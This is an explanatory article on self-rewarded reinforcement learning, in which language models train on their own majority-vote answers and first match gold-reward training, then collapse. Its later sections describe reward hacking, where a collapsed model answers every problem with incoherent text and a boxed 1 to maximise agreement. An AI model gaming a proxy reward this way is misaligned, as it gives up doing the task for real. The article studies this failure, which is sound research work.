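# Self-rewarded reasoning training: early parity with gold-reward reinforcement learning, then collapse

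## How a model is trained on its own majority vote

Self-rewarded training (SRT) is a form of reinforcement learning in which a language model learns to solve problems without being given the correct answers. The model attempts each problem many times, and each response earns 1 if its final answer matches the most common one and 0 otherwise. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar et al., 2025) introduced the method and tested it on mathematics. Accuracy at first rose about as fast as it did with correct labels, but it collapsed after longer training on hard problems.

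### Rewards from known answers

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each one at random from a probability distribution that depends on the problem and the text so far. Two attempts at the same problem can therefore contain different reasoning and reach different answers. In reinforcement learning, a training program samples several complete responses, known as rollouts, scores each one with a reward, and adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. For reasoning problems, the usual aim is to raise the pass rate, which is the share of the model's responses that are correct, averaged over all problems.

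The standard reward for this purpose is a gold reward, which compares the final answer with a known correct answer and ignores the reasoning. A response that reaches the right number through a bad argument therefore receives the full reward. *Expanding RL with Verifiable Rewards Across Diverse Domains* (2025) explains that the reward ignores the reasoning because reliably checking individual steps is still an open problem.

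Gold rewards work well in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the outcome. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* notes that open-ended tasks offer no such check, and that models produce too much material, which is also too complex, for people to grade it all. Even in mathematics, somebody has to have solved every training problem and recorded the answer in a form that a program can compare, which gets more expensive as the problems get harder. Shafayat and colleagues consider the extreme case, in which a model must train on problems whose solutions humans may not know in order to surpass human ability.

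### Why a vote can stand in for a label

The majority vote that replaces the known answer comes from work on using models after training. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang et al., 2023) sampled several responses to a question and took the most frequent final answer, which was more accurate than the answer from a single response.

A majority vote can be more accurate than a single response because the right answer only has to be more common than each wrong answer, so the "majority" is strictly a plurality. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a problem in 40% of its responses, and the other 60% are spread evenly over six wrong answers. Among 32 responses, about 13 will give the right answer and only about 3 will give each wrong one, so the vote is almost certain to be right. But if 30% of responses are right and 40% share one wrong answer,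 the vote will usually be wrong, and drawing more responses makes the error more certain.

Whether voting pays therefore depends on the mix of problems. Shafayat and colleagues express this as a "generation-verification gap", a term they take from Song and colleagues (2025). The accuracy of single responses is

$$\text{Acc}_{\text{gen}} = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y}\,\mathbf{1}[y = y^*],$$

where $x$ is a problem, $y$ a response to it, $y^*$ the correct solution, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 when it is false. The accuracy of a rule $f$ that selects one candidate out of $n$ is

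$$\text{Acc}_{\text{ver}}(n) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbf{1}[f(x, \{y_1, \dots, y_n\}) = y^*].$$

The gap is positive when the second number exceeds the first. In SRT the rule $f$ is the majority vote, and the method requires voting accuracy to exceed single-answer accuracy at every step of training. Shafayat and colleagues expect a useful training signal for as long as that holds, but they do not claim to prove it.

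The researchers measured the gap on three test sets. They sampled 32 responses to each question and compared the accuracy of the majority vote with the average accuracy of the individual responses, both over all questions and over only those where the responses agreed to a given degree. Voting was more accurate on all three sets. This supports the idea, but the gap must hold on the training problems and keep holding as the model changes. The gap is also an average over many problems, so it can be positive even when the vote is wrong on many of them.

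### From one round of votes to a continuous supply

In *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*, Huang and colleagues (2023) had already fine-tuned a model on responses that agreed with its majority answers. Prasad and colleagues (2024) similarly used self-consistency to build preference data. Shafayat and colleagues say this earlier work typically stopped after one or a few rounds. The votes came from a fixed model, which limited what training on them could achieve.

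*SeRL* (2025), which also trains models on majority votes, describes the limit more exactly. Within a single round, the accuracy of single responses on the training problems cannot rise above the accuracy of the vote before the round began. This is because a model that learned perfectly from its own votes would always give the voted answer, and so would be right exactly as often as the vote was. Further rounds can raise the limit only if the vote improves in between. SRT shortens each round to a single update. The model votes again every time, so any improvement or error feeds straight into the next set of labels.

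Zuo and colleagues (2025) developed nearly the same procedure at the same time and called it test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL). They too rewarded agreement with the majority answer, using a related update rule called GRPO. The two methods differ mainly in the choice of problems. TTRL trains on the unlabelled test questions themselves, just before the model answers them, whereas Shafayat and colleagues mostly trained on one set of problems and tested on others. Shafayat and colleagues also tried SRT in the test-time setting. This required no change to the algorithm, because SRT needs no labels and can therefore train on a test set as it would on any other set of problems.

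### The algorithm

One step of SRT runs as follows.

1. Sample a small batch of problems from the training set.
2. For each problem, draw $n$ rollouts from the current model.
3. Extract the final answer from each rollout and group the rollouts that share an answer.
4. Take the most frequent answer as the pseudo-label, which fills the place of the correct label.
5. Give each rollout a reward of 1 if its answer matches the pseudo-label and 0 if it does not.
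6. Update the model once with these rewards, then return to the first step and let the updated model produce fresh votes.

In symbols, the pseudo-label for a problem is

$$y_{\text{majority}} = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[\text{answer}(y_i) = a],$$

and the reward for rollout $y_i$, the pseudo-reward, is

$$r(y_i) = \mathbf{1}[\text{answer}(y_i) = y_{\text{majority}}].$$

Neither formula uses the correct answer. The rest is ordinary reinforcement learning, and SRT works with any of the common update rules. It takes no more compute than training on labels, because label-based methods already sample about 16 to 64 rollouts per problem, and SRT only has to count their answers to find the majority.

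The third step, grouping, limits the method to tasks whose final answers a program can recognise as the same, such as numbers. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Voting*, note that plain voting is of limited use for translation, because good translations of one sentence differ in their wording. *SeRL* gives mathematical proofs as another example, because the quality of the argument matters more than the last line.

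For the update, Shafayat and colleagues chose an algorithm named RLOO, short for "REINFORCE leave-one-out". It turns each reward into an advantage, the amount by which a rollout did better or worse than the other rollouts for the same problem:

$$A_i = r(y_i) - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r(y_j).$$

The second term is the average reward of the other $n-1$ rollouts. Some rival algorithms, such as PPO, train a second network to estimate what reward to expect; RLOO reads the estimate off the batch. The model then moves in the direction

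$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} A_i \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x),$$

where $\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$ is the probability that the model with parameters $\theta$ gives to rollout $y_i$. A positive advantage makes the whole rollout more probable, reasoning included, and a negative one makes it less probable.

### One problem worked through

Suppose the correct answer to a problem is 15, but of 32 rollouts, 20 answer 12, 8 answer 15 and 4 give other answers. The pseudo-label is then 12, which is wrong. A rollout's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of the other 31. The 20 rollouts that answer 12 each get a reward of 1 and an advantage of 1 − 19/31, or about +0.39. The other 12 each get a reward of 0 and an advantage of 0 − 20/31, or about −0.65. A gold reward would instead give 1 to the 8 rollouts that answer 15 and 0 to the rest, so the advantages would be different.

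| Final answer | Rollouts | Advantage under the vote | Advantage under the gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (majority, wrong) | 20 | +0.39 | −0.26 |
| 15 (correct) | 8 | −0.65 | +0.77 |
| Other (wrong) | 4 | −0.65 | −0.26 |

The vote pushes the model the wrong way on 28 of the 32 rollouts. It makes the common mistake more common and discourages the correct responses as much as the stray errors. Wu, Tan and colleagues report in *Beyond Majority Voting* that correct solutions are often in the minority on complex reasoning tasks, so this case is realistic. The vote pushes the model the right way only on the 4 stray rollouts, which suggests that a wrong vote can still do some good. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) examines this effect.

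Now suppose the correct answer had been 12. The pseudo-label would match the correct label, so all 32 rewards and the resulting update would be the same under both schemes. SRT therefore differs from training on gold rewards only on problems where the vote is wrong.

If all 32 rollouts agree, each gets a reward of 1. Subtracting the mean reward of the other 31 gives every rollout an advantage of 1 − 31/31 = 0, so the problem contributes no learning signal, whether the unanimous answer is right or wrong. When $m$ of $n$ rollouts are in the majority, each of them has an advantage of $(n-m)/(n-1)$, which shrinks towards zero as agreement grows. The gap between voting and single-answer accuracy also closes, since a vote among identical answers is no more accurate than any one of them.

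Gold rewards also provide no training signal on some problems, though on different ones. If no rollout is correct, every gold reward is 0, every advantage is 0, and the model learns nothing. The vote still picks an answer, and SRT reinforces that wrong answer unless the rollouts are unanimous, so it can keep updating the model on problems far beyond its ability when gold rewards would not.

### The experimental settings

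Most experiments in the May version start from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a math model from Alibaba with about seven billion parameters. Shafayat and colleagues repeated the main runs on the larger Qwen3-14B-Base, which they chose because it had not been trained further on reasoning tasks after pretraining. Both models belong to the Qwen family, so their agreement is weaker evidence that the findings generalize than agreement between two unrelated models would have been.

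Each step used 16 problems with 32 rollouts apiece, or 512 responses, and the learning rate was 10⁻⁶. The sampling temperature was 1.0, so rollouts came from the model's own distribution without sharpening. Responses were limited to 3,072 tokens because the 7B model can handle only 4,096 for problem and response together. Rollouts with no answer that a program can extract don't count in the vote, and if none of the 32 yields an answer, the problem is left out of that update.

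The training program subtracted a small penalty from the reward to discourage the model from drifting far from its starting point. The penalty was 0.001 times the KL divergence, estimated on the sampled responses, which measures how far the trained model's output distribution has moved from the starting model's. The advantages in the worked example leave this penalty out. When all rollouts on a problem give the same answer, only the penalty can still change the model, and its effect is weak at this coefficient.

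Three training sets supplied the problems, and they differ a good deal in size and difficulty:

- DAPO has 17,398 problems, most of them from Art of Problem Solving, a training site for mathematics competitions. It is the hard set, and one pass through it takes nearly 1,100 steps.
- MATH has 12,000 training problems, which are easier on the whole. One pass takes 750 steps.
- The AIME set has 919 problems from the 1983 to 2023 editions of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, enough for fewer than 60 steps per pass.

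Shafayat and colleagues tested on problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME and from the AMC, another American competition. They measured the accuracy of single responses, averaged over 32 attempts at each problem, and took the mean of the three test sets to reduce noise. The main SRT runs used correct labels only for this measurement. The comparison runs used the same RLOO algorithm with gold rewards.

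## What the experiments found, and how to recognise a collapse

With two of the three training sets, MATH and the older AIME problems, Shafayat and colleagues found that SRT raised accuracy on the test competitions about as much as gold rewards did. The two methods' best scores agreed within statistical uncertainty. With DAPO, the hard set, SRT matched gold rewards only at first. Its best score was about 75% of the score that gold rewards finally reached, and its accuracy then fell while the gold run kept improving.

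### How close SRT came to gold rewards

At its peak, SRT roughly doubled the accuracy of the base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on all three training sets. On DAPO, its peak accuracy was 75% of that reached with gold rewards, but this somewhat overstates SRT's share of the improvement, because the base model could already solve some of the test problems. If SRT doubled the base accuracy, gold rewards multiplied it by about 2.7, so SRT delivered about 60% of the improvement that gold rewards did.

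The scores for SRT are also peak scores, and finding the peak requires checking the model on labelled problems during training. The test sets are small too, with only 30 problems in each year's AIME, so a modest difference between SRT and gold rewards could easily go unnoticed. Averaging over 32 attempts reduces the noise from sampling responses, but not the noise from which problems are on the test.

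The AIME run's stability is weak evidence about longer training. The run lasted ten passes through its problems, or about 570 steps, and accuracy on DAPO peaked at around 400 to 600 steps before declining. On MATH, SRT matched gold rewards at first, but its accuracy collapsed after more than two passes (1,500 steps).

The decline on DAPO began before the model had finished its first pass. Repeating the same problems too often cannot have caused it.

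Qwen3-14B-Base behaved similarly, although it is twice the size and was pretrained differently. It stayed stable on MATH, had mixed results on AIME and collapsed on DAPO, the hard set.

In an October 2025 revision of their paper, the researchers added synthetic reasoning tasks. They also reported that training improved both the model's single answers and its majority votes, so for a while the labels it trained on got better.

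### The signs of a collapse

Someone watching the DAPO run would have noticed the following signs, in this order:

1. The pseudo-reward jumps, because the model has suddenly become much more consistent.
2. The KL divergence from the starting model jumps.
3. Accuracy on held-out problems falls.

The signs are ordered by how soon they become visible, although the three changes happened at nearly the same point in the run. The training program computes the pseudo-reward and the KL divergence at every step without labels, but the fall in accuracy appears only at the next test on problems with known answers.

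A high pseudo-reward alone does not show that a run has collapsed. When Shafayat and colleagues trained on an easier third of DAPO, the pseudo-reward quickly settled at around 0.9 and accuracy held up. Agreement also rises in a healthy run, as the model gives correct answers more consistently. In the full DAPO run, the warning signs were the sudden rise in agreement and the jump in KL divergence.

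By step 1,200 the model was answering every problem with a few incoherent tokens and a boxed 1 (these models put their final answer in a box). One test problem was to count the positive perfect squares below 2023 that are divisible by 5. The answer is 8. Before training, the model started by working out which square roots to count. After the collapse, it wrote "espionage", a dash and a boxed 1. For a problem about number bases, it wrote a string of slashes and a boxed 1.

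This output earns the full pseudo-reward because all the rollouts agree on every problem. Shafayat and colleagues call this reward hacking, since the model has maximised agreement, the proxy for correctness, without answering correctly.

### Repetitions by other groups

The closest repetition is in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* by He, Zuo and colleagues (2026). They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a much smaller model, on DAPO, once with majority-vote rewards and once with gold rewards, and tested it on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023. Early in training, the majority-vote run matched or beat the gold-reward run on all three tests. Its accuracy then fell while the pseudo-reward kept rising, all within about 260 steps.

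He and colleagues also tracked reward accuracy, which measures how often the pseudo-reward equals the reward the correct label would have given. It fell along with test accuracy. The fault was therefore in the labels, because the vote rewarded more and more wrong answers during training.

To check whether a badly chosen setting had caused the failure, the group varied the sampling temperature, the mini-batch size, the KL penalty and the number of rollouts. They tested five kinds of reward that a model can compute from its own outputs, including the majority vote. Nearly every configuration eventually deteriorated, and even the most stable ones collapsed at roughly 1,000 steps. The settings considerably affected when the collapse happened, which is one reason to give little weight to the exact step at which any single run fails.

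In *Don't Peek at the Answer*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared votes with gold rewards on three models, training each on 7,500 MATH problems. When a run collapsed late, they reported results from its best checkpoint (a saved copy of the model), which they chose using a labelled validation set. The table gives the percentage of correct responses on MATH-500, which has 500 test problems of the same kind as the training problems, and on the harder AIME 2024.

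| Model | MATH-500: before | Vote | Gold | AIME 2024: before | Vote | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 46.9 | 59.6 | 68.3 | 3.1 | 2.1 | 6.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 44.4 | 48.4 | 47.5 | 6.9 | 8.3 | 10.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.2 | 71.0 | 75.1 | 4.4 | 11.3 | 18.3 |

These results are less favourable to voting than those of Shafayat and colleagues, even though choosing the best checkpoint favours voting. On AIME 2024, gold rewards gave higher scores than voting for all three models. For Qwen2.5-7B the difference was seven percentage points, well outside the 95% confidence intervals of about two points either way. Averaged over nine benchmarks, which also cover programming, following instructions and general knowledge, voting produced between 75% and 83% of the improvement from gold rewards.

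Both groups trained on MATH, so the training problems alone cannot explain why one found parity with gold-reward training and the other found a gap. The starting model is a more likely reason, because Shafayat and colleagues used a version of Qwen2.5 with extra training in mathematics, whose votes were probably right more often.

Ye and colleagues then extended training to ten passes through the data. Under majority voting, accuracy fell almost to zero and the model gave trivial responses that nearly all agreed. The number of different final answers in each batch of problems dropped rapidly as accuracy collapsed. Eventually the model gave the same answer to every problem in a batch, and then the same answer across batches. When training started from Qwen3-14B-Base, there was no immediate collapse, but performance still declined late in training.

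The failure also occurs outside mathematics. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, trained models on 1,024 problems at a time, some from physics, chemistry and biology. On the science problems, Qwen2.5-3B improved for a while under majority voting but collapsed after 500 steps, as its responses converged on a single output.

### Why entropy and KL divergence can mislead

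The reports differ on entropy, which measures how unpredictable the model's next token is. Shafayat and colleagues describe the text after the collapse as close to random, with very high entropy. In the run by He and colleagues, entropy fell faster than it did under gold rewards.

The two observations may come from different stages of training. He et al. followed a model as it grew more confident and began to fail, while the random text comes from a model trained far past its peak. But the runs also used different models and update rules, which could explain the difference instead.

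Average entropy over all tokens is a poor guide to the part of the response that earns the reward. The final answer takes up only a few tokens at the end of what may be hundreds. If a model writes unpredictable text before an answer that never changes, as it did in the DAPO run, the average entropy will be high even though the answer is completely predictable.

KL divergence has the same weakness. In the runs by Ye and colleagues, overall KL divergence stayed low even as accuracy approached zero. When they measured the final-answer tokens separately from the reasoning tokens, they found that divergence had risen sharply on the answer and much more slowly on the reasoning. Shafayat and colleagues saw a jump in overall KL divergence, presumably because the reasoning in their run had disintegrated too. Such a jump is therefore a good reason to suspect a collapse, but a run can collapse without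 one.

The number of different final answers across a batch is a more direct sign, and like the other two it requires no labels. Sixteen unrelated competition problems should have mostly different answers. If the rollouts for each problem agree but the answers still differ between problems, the model may just have become confident, but if it gives the same answer to all sixteen, it has stopped responding to the questions. The count would be less informative on multiple-choice tests, where unrelated questions often share an answer.

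### Whether early parity shows that the votes were good

Early parity may not mean that the votes were nearly as informative as correct labels. Shao and colleagues (2025), whose work Rahman and colleagues discuss, found that random or incorrect rewards sometimes improve a model as much as correct ones, and that techniques which succeed on one family of models often fail on others. Qwen models are the prominent example of such gains. If almost any reward improves a Qwen model for a few hundred steps, then matching gold rewards over that period is weak evidence that the votes were informative. A run with random rewards would have tested this directly, but the May version of the SRT paper, which compares the method with gold rewards, doesn't include one.

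Rahman and colleagues took training sets of 2,048 problems with known answers and replaced a share of the answers with the model's own most common wrong answer. A mistaken majority vote would supply the same label, but here the labels stayed fixed during training. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70% of the labels corrupted, while Meta's Llama models deteriorated once half were wrong. A Qwen model can learn well from labels that are mostly wrong, so its early progress under SRT is a poor guide to how many of the votes were right.

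Qwen models may also have seen some of the test problems during pretraining. AIME 2025 partly controls for this in the main SRT runs, because the competition took place in February 2025, several months after Qwen2.5-Math was released. SRT matched gold rewards on that test too after training on MATH and on the older AIME problems, so memorised test answers cannot explain the whole result. The training problems, however, had been public for years. A model that remembered their answers would vote correctly on them, and SRT would then come close to training on gold labels. In that case, parity with these two training sets would not show that voting works on problems that are new to the model.

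Evidence from other model families is mixed. He et al. trained seven models on majority votes and recorded the step at which reward accuracy fell below 1%. A Llama model and an OLMo model (from the Allen Institute for AI) reached that point within 40 steps, while the five Qwen models took between 160 and 383. However, the Llama and OLMo models gained only about one percentage point or less on AIME 2024 from gold rewards, so they were poorly suited to this kind of training whatever the reward.

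Rahman and colleagues found that majority voting helped only a Qwen model specialised in mathematics and failed with their other models, including Llama. But Ye and colleagues raised the accuracy of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, from 68.8% to 78.6%, the same as with gold rewards. The two studies used different training problems and tests. Ye and colleagues also reported the best checkpoint, while Rahman and colleagues judged the methods over prolonged training, so a temporary gain followed by a collapse counted as a failure. The GSM8K result is the best evidence that early parity can occur outside the Qwen family, though its problems are easier than those in the AIME.

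Rahman and colleagues also tried to make a Llama model more like a Qwen one before reinforcement learning. They trained Llama-3.2-3B on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, then on solutions to 43,500 problems that included the reasoning. The model then did improve under majority voting, both on mathematics and on a science test. Training on the same text and then on final solutions without the reasoning did not have this effect. The solutions with reasoning made the model's own reasoning more faithful, meaning that its written steps better supported its answer. So the advantage of Qwen models under voting depends at least partly on what they learned beforehand, and training can give a model from another family some of that advantage.

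## Why the same reward helps first and fails later

The SRT reward depends only on agreement, so the collapsed model earned full reward by giving the same answer to every problem. Shafayat and colleagues conclude that such a policy is optimal under their objective, so extended training can be expected to produce one. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that answers "0" to every mathematics problem.

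This argument shows that collapse is possible, but not that it must happen or when. A model would also earn the full reward if it solved every problem correctly every time, or if it gave each problem its own wrong answer and never varied it. The outcome therefore depends on which of these behaviors the updates reach first. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that training settles on the fixed answer when it is easier to learn than the task itself. That is plausible, but it doesn't explain why accuracy improves for hundreds of steps beforehand.

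### How voting sharpens the answer to one problem

He and colleagues prove a theorem about a single problem. They start from the objective

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_k),$$

where $r$ is the pseudo-reward, $\pi_k$ is the model before the update, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for moving away from it. Let $p_k$ be the probability that the model gives the majority answer. The best policy under this objective gives that answer with probability

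$$p^*_{k+1} = \frac{p_k\, e^{1/\beta}}{p_k\, e^{1/\beta} + (1 - p_k)}.$$

Each round multiplies the odds of the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. If $\beta = 1$ and the majority answer starts at 40%, the first round raises its odds from about 0.67 to 1.81, which is a probability of about 64%. The next rounds give 83%, 93% and 97%. The multiplier doesn't depend on whether the majority answer is correct, so a wrong majority grows just as fast.

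A real gradient step covers only part of this distance. The theorem therefore assumes that the majority answer stays the same throughout training and that every update makes at least some minimum progress. Under these assumptions, the probability of the majority answer converges to 1, and the remaining gap shrinks geometrically. The value $\beta = 1$ is only for illustration. With a coefficient as small as the 0.001 in SRT, the formula would put the probability at practically 100% after one round, so in practice the learning rate determines how fast the probability rises.

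To check the theorem, He and colleagues trained a model on four MATH-500 problems, one at a time, with 1,024 rollouts per vote. The majority answer to each problem never changed. It started with 7% to 15% of the rollouts, gained share at each of the first ten steps, and had 98.5% to 99.8% after 50 steps.

Sharpening explains part of the early gain because it raises the accuracy of single responses to that of the first vote. Neither sharpening nor a single round of training on fixed votes can raise it further, but training in practice can. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* cites a run by Zuo and colleagues in which the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 ended above its initial voting accuracy of 66.4%.

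The theorem does not describe the full collapse either. In the limit it predicts, each problem keeps its initial majority answer, and the responses that lead to that answer keep their original relative probabilities, so the reasoning should still read like the starting model's. The DAPO run instead ended with incoherent text and a boxed 1 as the answer to every problem. The majority answer must therefore have changed on nearly every problem, which violates the theorem's first assumption.

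He and colleagues defend that assumption in two steps: with enough rollouts, the vote finds the model's most probable answer, and training then only makes that answer more probable. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) supports the first step by proving that, for problems with two possible answers, the chance of the vote missing the more probable one falls exponentially with the number of rollouts. The second step is safe only when the model trains on a single problem, because in ordinary training, updates for other problems also change the model's answer to this one.

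In another experiment, He and colleagues drew eight rollouts for each of 1,024 problems, then held the rewards fixed for 1,024 updates instead of voting again. The pseudo-reward reached 1, but accuracy on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023 fell to zero. Sharpening alone should have left the model roughly as accurate on those tests as its initial vote, so the updates probably did damage that spread from problem to problem.

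### Why wrong votes do little harm in a large batch

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang) argues that the unit to study is the update from a whole batch of problems. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base twice on the same sequence of problems, 256 per step, once with vote-based rewards and once with gold rewards. They also recorded the gradient of every response for five starting models, three Qwen and two Llama, which let them compute the update that any reward would have produced from the same responses.

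In batches of 64 to 128 problems, a problem's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. The other problems in the batch caused the rest, because all of them update the same parameters. In the first training batch, the majority answer was wrong on 76 of the problems under study. The researchers estimate that the vote-based update still made correct answers more likely on 82% of those problems.

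Whether wrong votes mislead the model then depends on how their errors add up. The error of a wrong vote is the difference between the gradient it produces and the gradient that the correct label would have produced. If the errors point in unrelated directions, they mostly cancel, and their sum grows only with the square root of their number. Gold gradients partly share a direction, so in a large batch their sum grows in proportion to the number of problems. Wilson and colleagues put this in a formula:

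$$R^2 = \varepsilon\, \frac{s_e^2}{s_g^2} \cdot \frac{1 + (\varepsilon B - 1)\rho_e}{1 + (B - 1)\rho_g}.$$

Here $R$ is the size of the misdirected part of the vote update (the part at right angles to the gold update) relative to the size of the gold update. $B$ is the number of problems, and $\varepsilon$ is the share of them with a wrong vote. The quantities $s_e$ and $s_g$ are the typical sizes of the misdirected errors and the gold gradients, and $\rho_e$ and $\rho_g$ measure how strongly the errors and the gradients each share a common direction. If $\rho_e$ is zero, $R$ shrinks towards zero as the batch grows, however many votes are wrong, but if $\rho_e$ is positive, some misdirection remains at any batch size.

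On Qwen3-4B-Base, the gold gradients had an average alignment of 0.022 on problems where the majority answer was correct and 0.0066 where it was wrong. The average alignment for the vote's errors was 0.0004 and 0.0002, respectively, which is about the level that random rewards produce.

The researchers also measured the cosine between whole updates, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Two gold updates computed from different problems had a cosine of only 0.37 to 0.84, so the researchers corrected for the noise from sampling different problems. After this correction, the cosine between the vote update and the gold update was about 1 on all five models.

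They then corrupted the gold rewards used to train Qwen3-1.7B-Base, either at random or by a rule applied to every problem. The rule gave the wrong reward to the longest correct responses and the shortest incorrect ones.

| Reward | Responses with a wrong reward | Corrected cosine with gold |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| Random flips | 20% | 1.01 |
| Flips by the shared rule | 20% | 0.29 |
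| Flips by the shared rule | 31% | −0.13 |

At a 20% error rate, random errors left the update's direction intact (a value just above 1 is estimation noise), but shared errors ruined it. At 31%, the rule turned the update away from the gold direction altogether.

Progress can also spread from one problem to another. Before training, the majority answer was wrong for 66 of the 134 hardest problems in MATH-500. After 20 steps of majority-vote training on other problems, it was correct for 13 of those 66. That is about three times as many as chance differences between samples would produce, and sharpening the answers to each problem separately could not have done this.

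These measurements probably make voting look better than it was in the SRT runs on DAPO. The main cosines exclude problems whose rollouts were all right or all wrong, because the gold gradient there is zero. In the Qwen3-4B-Base batch, this removed 92 of the 256 problems. With those problems included, the corrected cosine was still 0.985, but the misdirected part of the vote update rose from 0.43 to 0.75 of the gold update's size. A hard training set contains more problems that the model never solves. The researchers also estimate that the shared gold signal begins to dominate in batches of about 40 to 50 problems. SRT used 16 per step, so its errors would have cancelled less completely within each update.

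### How errors could grow into a single answer

Even with large batches, the two training runs diverged. After 20 steps, the accuracy of a 64-response vote on MATH-500 had risen from 0.747 to 0.845 with gold rewards but only to 0.772 with majority-vote training, about a quarter of the gain. Single-response accuracy rose by nearly the same amount in both runs, 26 percentage points with gold rewards and 24 with majority-vote training. Majority-vote training therefore reduced the vote's lead over single responses, which SRT needs in order to learn, by about 21 points.

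A larger batch did not close the gap at step 10, so errors within single updates are probably not the cause. Wilson and colleagues also compared the errors of different steps, from step 3 to step 11, and found an average cosine similarity of 0.03, compared with 0.001 for random rewards and 0.40 for gold gradients. This small overlap made the errors accumulate slightly faster than independent errors would.

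The study trained only one model, for 20 steps, which used about as many responses as 160 steps of SRT. SRT took far more responses than that to reach its peak on DAPO. The batch-level account is therefore good evidence about why votes work early, but no collapse occurred during the run.

The two accounts disagree about problems where the majority answer is wrong. According to the sharpening theorem, training entrenches the wrong answer, while in the batch-level account the outcome depends largely on the other problems in the batch. Some of the disagreement arises because He and colleagues tested their theorem on isolated problems, where no other problems in the batch could affect the result. They also found that training on 32 problems with almost entirely wrong votes still improved accuracy on AIME 2024, which fits the batch-level account better than their theorem.

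Together, the accounts suggest how training could collapse to a single answer, though neither group tested this inference. Suppose the model often guesses on hard problems and gives a simple answer, such as 1, slightly too often. Where the guesses are scattered, a few extra rollouts can make 1 the majority answer. Each problem where this happens pushes the model towards 1, so the errors add up instead of cancelling out. The answer then becomes more common on other problems, wins more votes there, and is reinforced again, so that sharpening acts on the whole training set at once.

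This would explain why hard problems make the collapse happen sooner, since an answer with 10% of the rollouts is much easier to overtake than one with 80%. Measuring how closely the errors align before and during a collapse would test the idea.

### How the update rule penalises dissent

As agreement grows, the update rule treats the remaining dissenters more harshly. Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *JURY-RL*, work this out for GRPO, which subtracts the average reward of the group and then divides by the standard deviation of its rewards. If a share $v$ of the rollouts gives the majority answer, the advantages are

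$$A_{\text{majority}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-v}{v}}, \qquad A_{\text{dissent}} = -\sqrt{\frac{v}{1-v}}.$$

RLOO, the rule in the SRT experiments, does not divide by the standard deviation. For 32 rollouts, the two rules compare as follows.

| Rollouts in the majority | RLOO: majority | RLOO: dissenter | GRPO: majority | GRPO: dissenter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | +0.39 | −0.65 | +0.77 | −1.29 |
| 28 | +0.13 | −0.90 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
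| 31 | +0.03 | −1.00 | +0.18 | −5.57 |

When 31 of 32 rollouts agree, the other one gets an advantage of −5.57 under GRPO and −1 under RLOO. The update applies this full penalty even if that rollout is the only correct one.

The rules also differ in how much weight they give to nearly unanimous problems. Under RLOO, the advantages of the majority rollouts sum to 7.7 when 20 agree and 1 when 31 agree, a drop of 87%. Under GRPO, the sum falls by only 64%, from 15.5 to 5.6. GRPO therefore continues to push the model towards unanimity on problems that have little effect on training under RLOO.

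Chen and colleagues argue that the penalty on rollouts that disagree with the majority grows without limit and so drives the model towards a single answer. With a finite number of rollouts, the penalty is bounded. It cannot exceed $\sqrt{31}$ in a group of 32, and when all the rollouts agree, every advantage is zero. Dividing by the standard deviation may speed up a collapse, but it isn't necessary for one, since SRT also collapsed under RLOO, which doesn't divide by it.

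### Why small training sets stay stable

When all of a model's responses to a problem agree, the training signal disappears, which may prevent collapse on small training sets. When Shafayat and colleagues used SRT for test-time training on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, accuracy soon levelled off and did not collapse. For nearly every problem, the model came to give the same answer on each attempt, but because accuracy stayed high, the answers must still have differed from problem to problem. Across their test sets, the accuracy of a vote over 32 responses was modestly higher than before training, with larger gains on the larger sets.

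According to the researchers, the model quickly settles on an answer to each of the 30 problems, after which its rollouts all give the same answer and the updates stop. A large training set keeps supplying new problems on which the rollouts give different answers. The model cannot memorise answers to problems it has not seen, so it needs a general way to make its answers match, and the simplest is to give the same answer to every problem.

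He and colleagues tested the effect of training-set size by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on random subsets of DAPO with 32, 128, 512, 2,048, 8,192 and 16,384 problems, always for 600 steps of 32 problems. Runs with up to 128 problems stayed stable, and runs with 512 or more collapsed. When they repeated the three smallest sizes with three random seeds, none of the 32-problem runs collapsed and all of the 512-problem runs did.

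Because the number of steps was fixed, the model saw each problem 600 times in the smallest set and only about once in the largest, so repetition alone does not cause the collapse. He et al. think that a small set changes the model's behaviour locally, on those problems, without changing its general reasoning. Consistent with this, KL divergence from the starting model reached only 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512. Training on the 40 problems of AMC 2023 also improved accuracy both there and on AIME 2024, while accuracy in a DAPO run with the same batch size rose and then fell.

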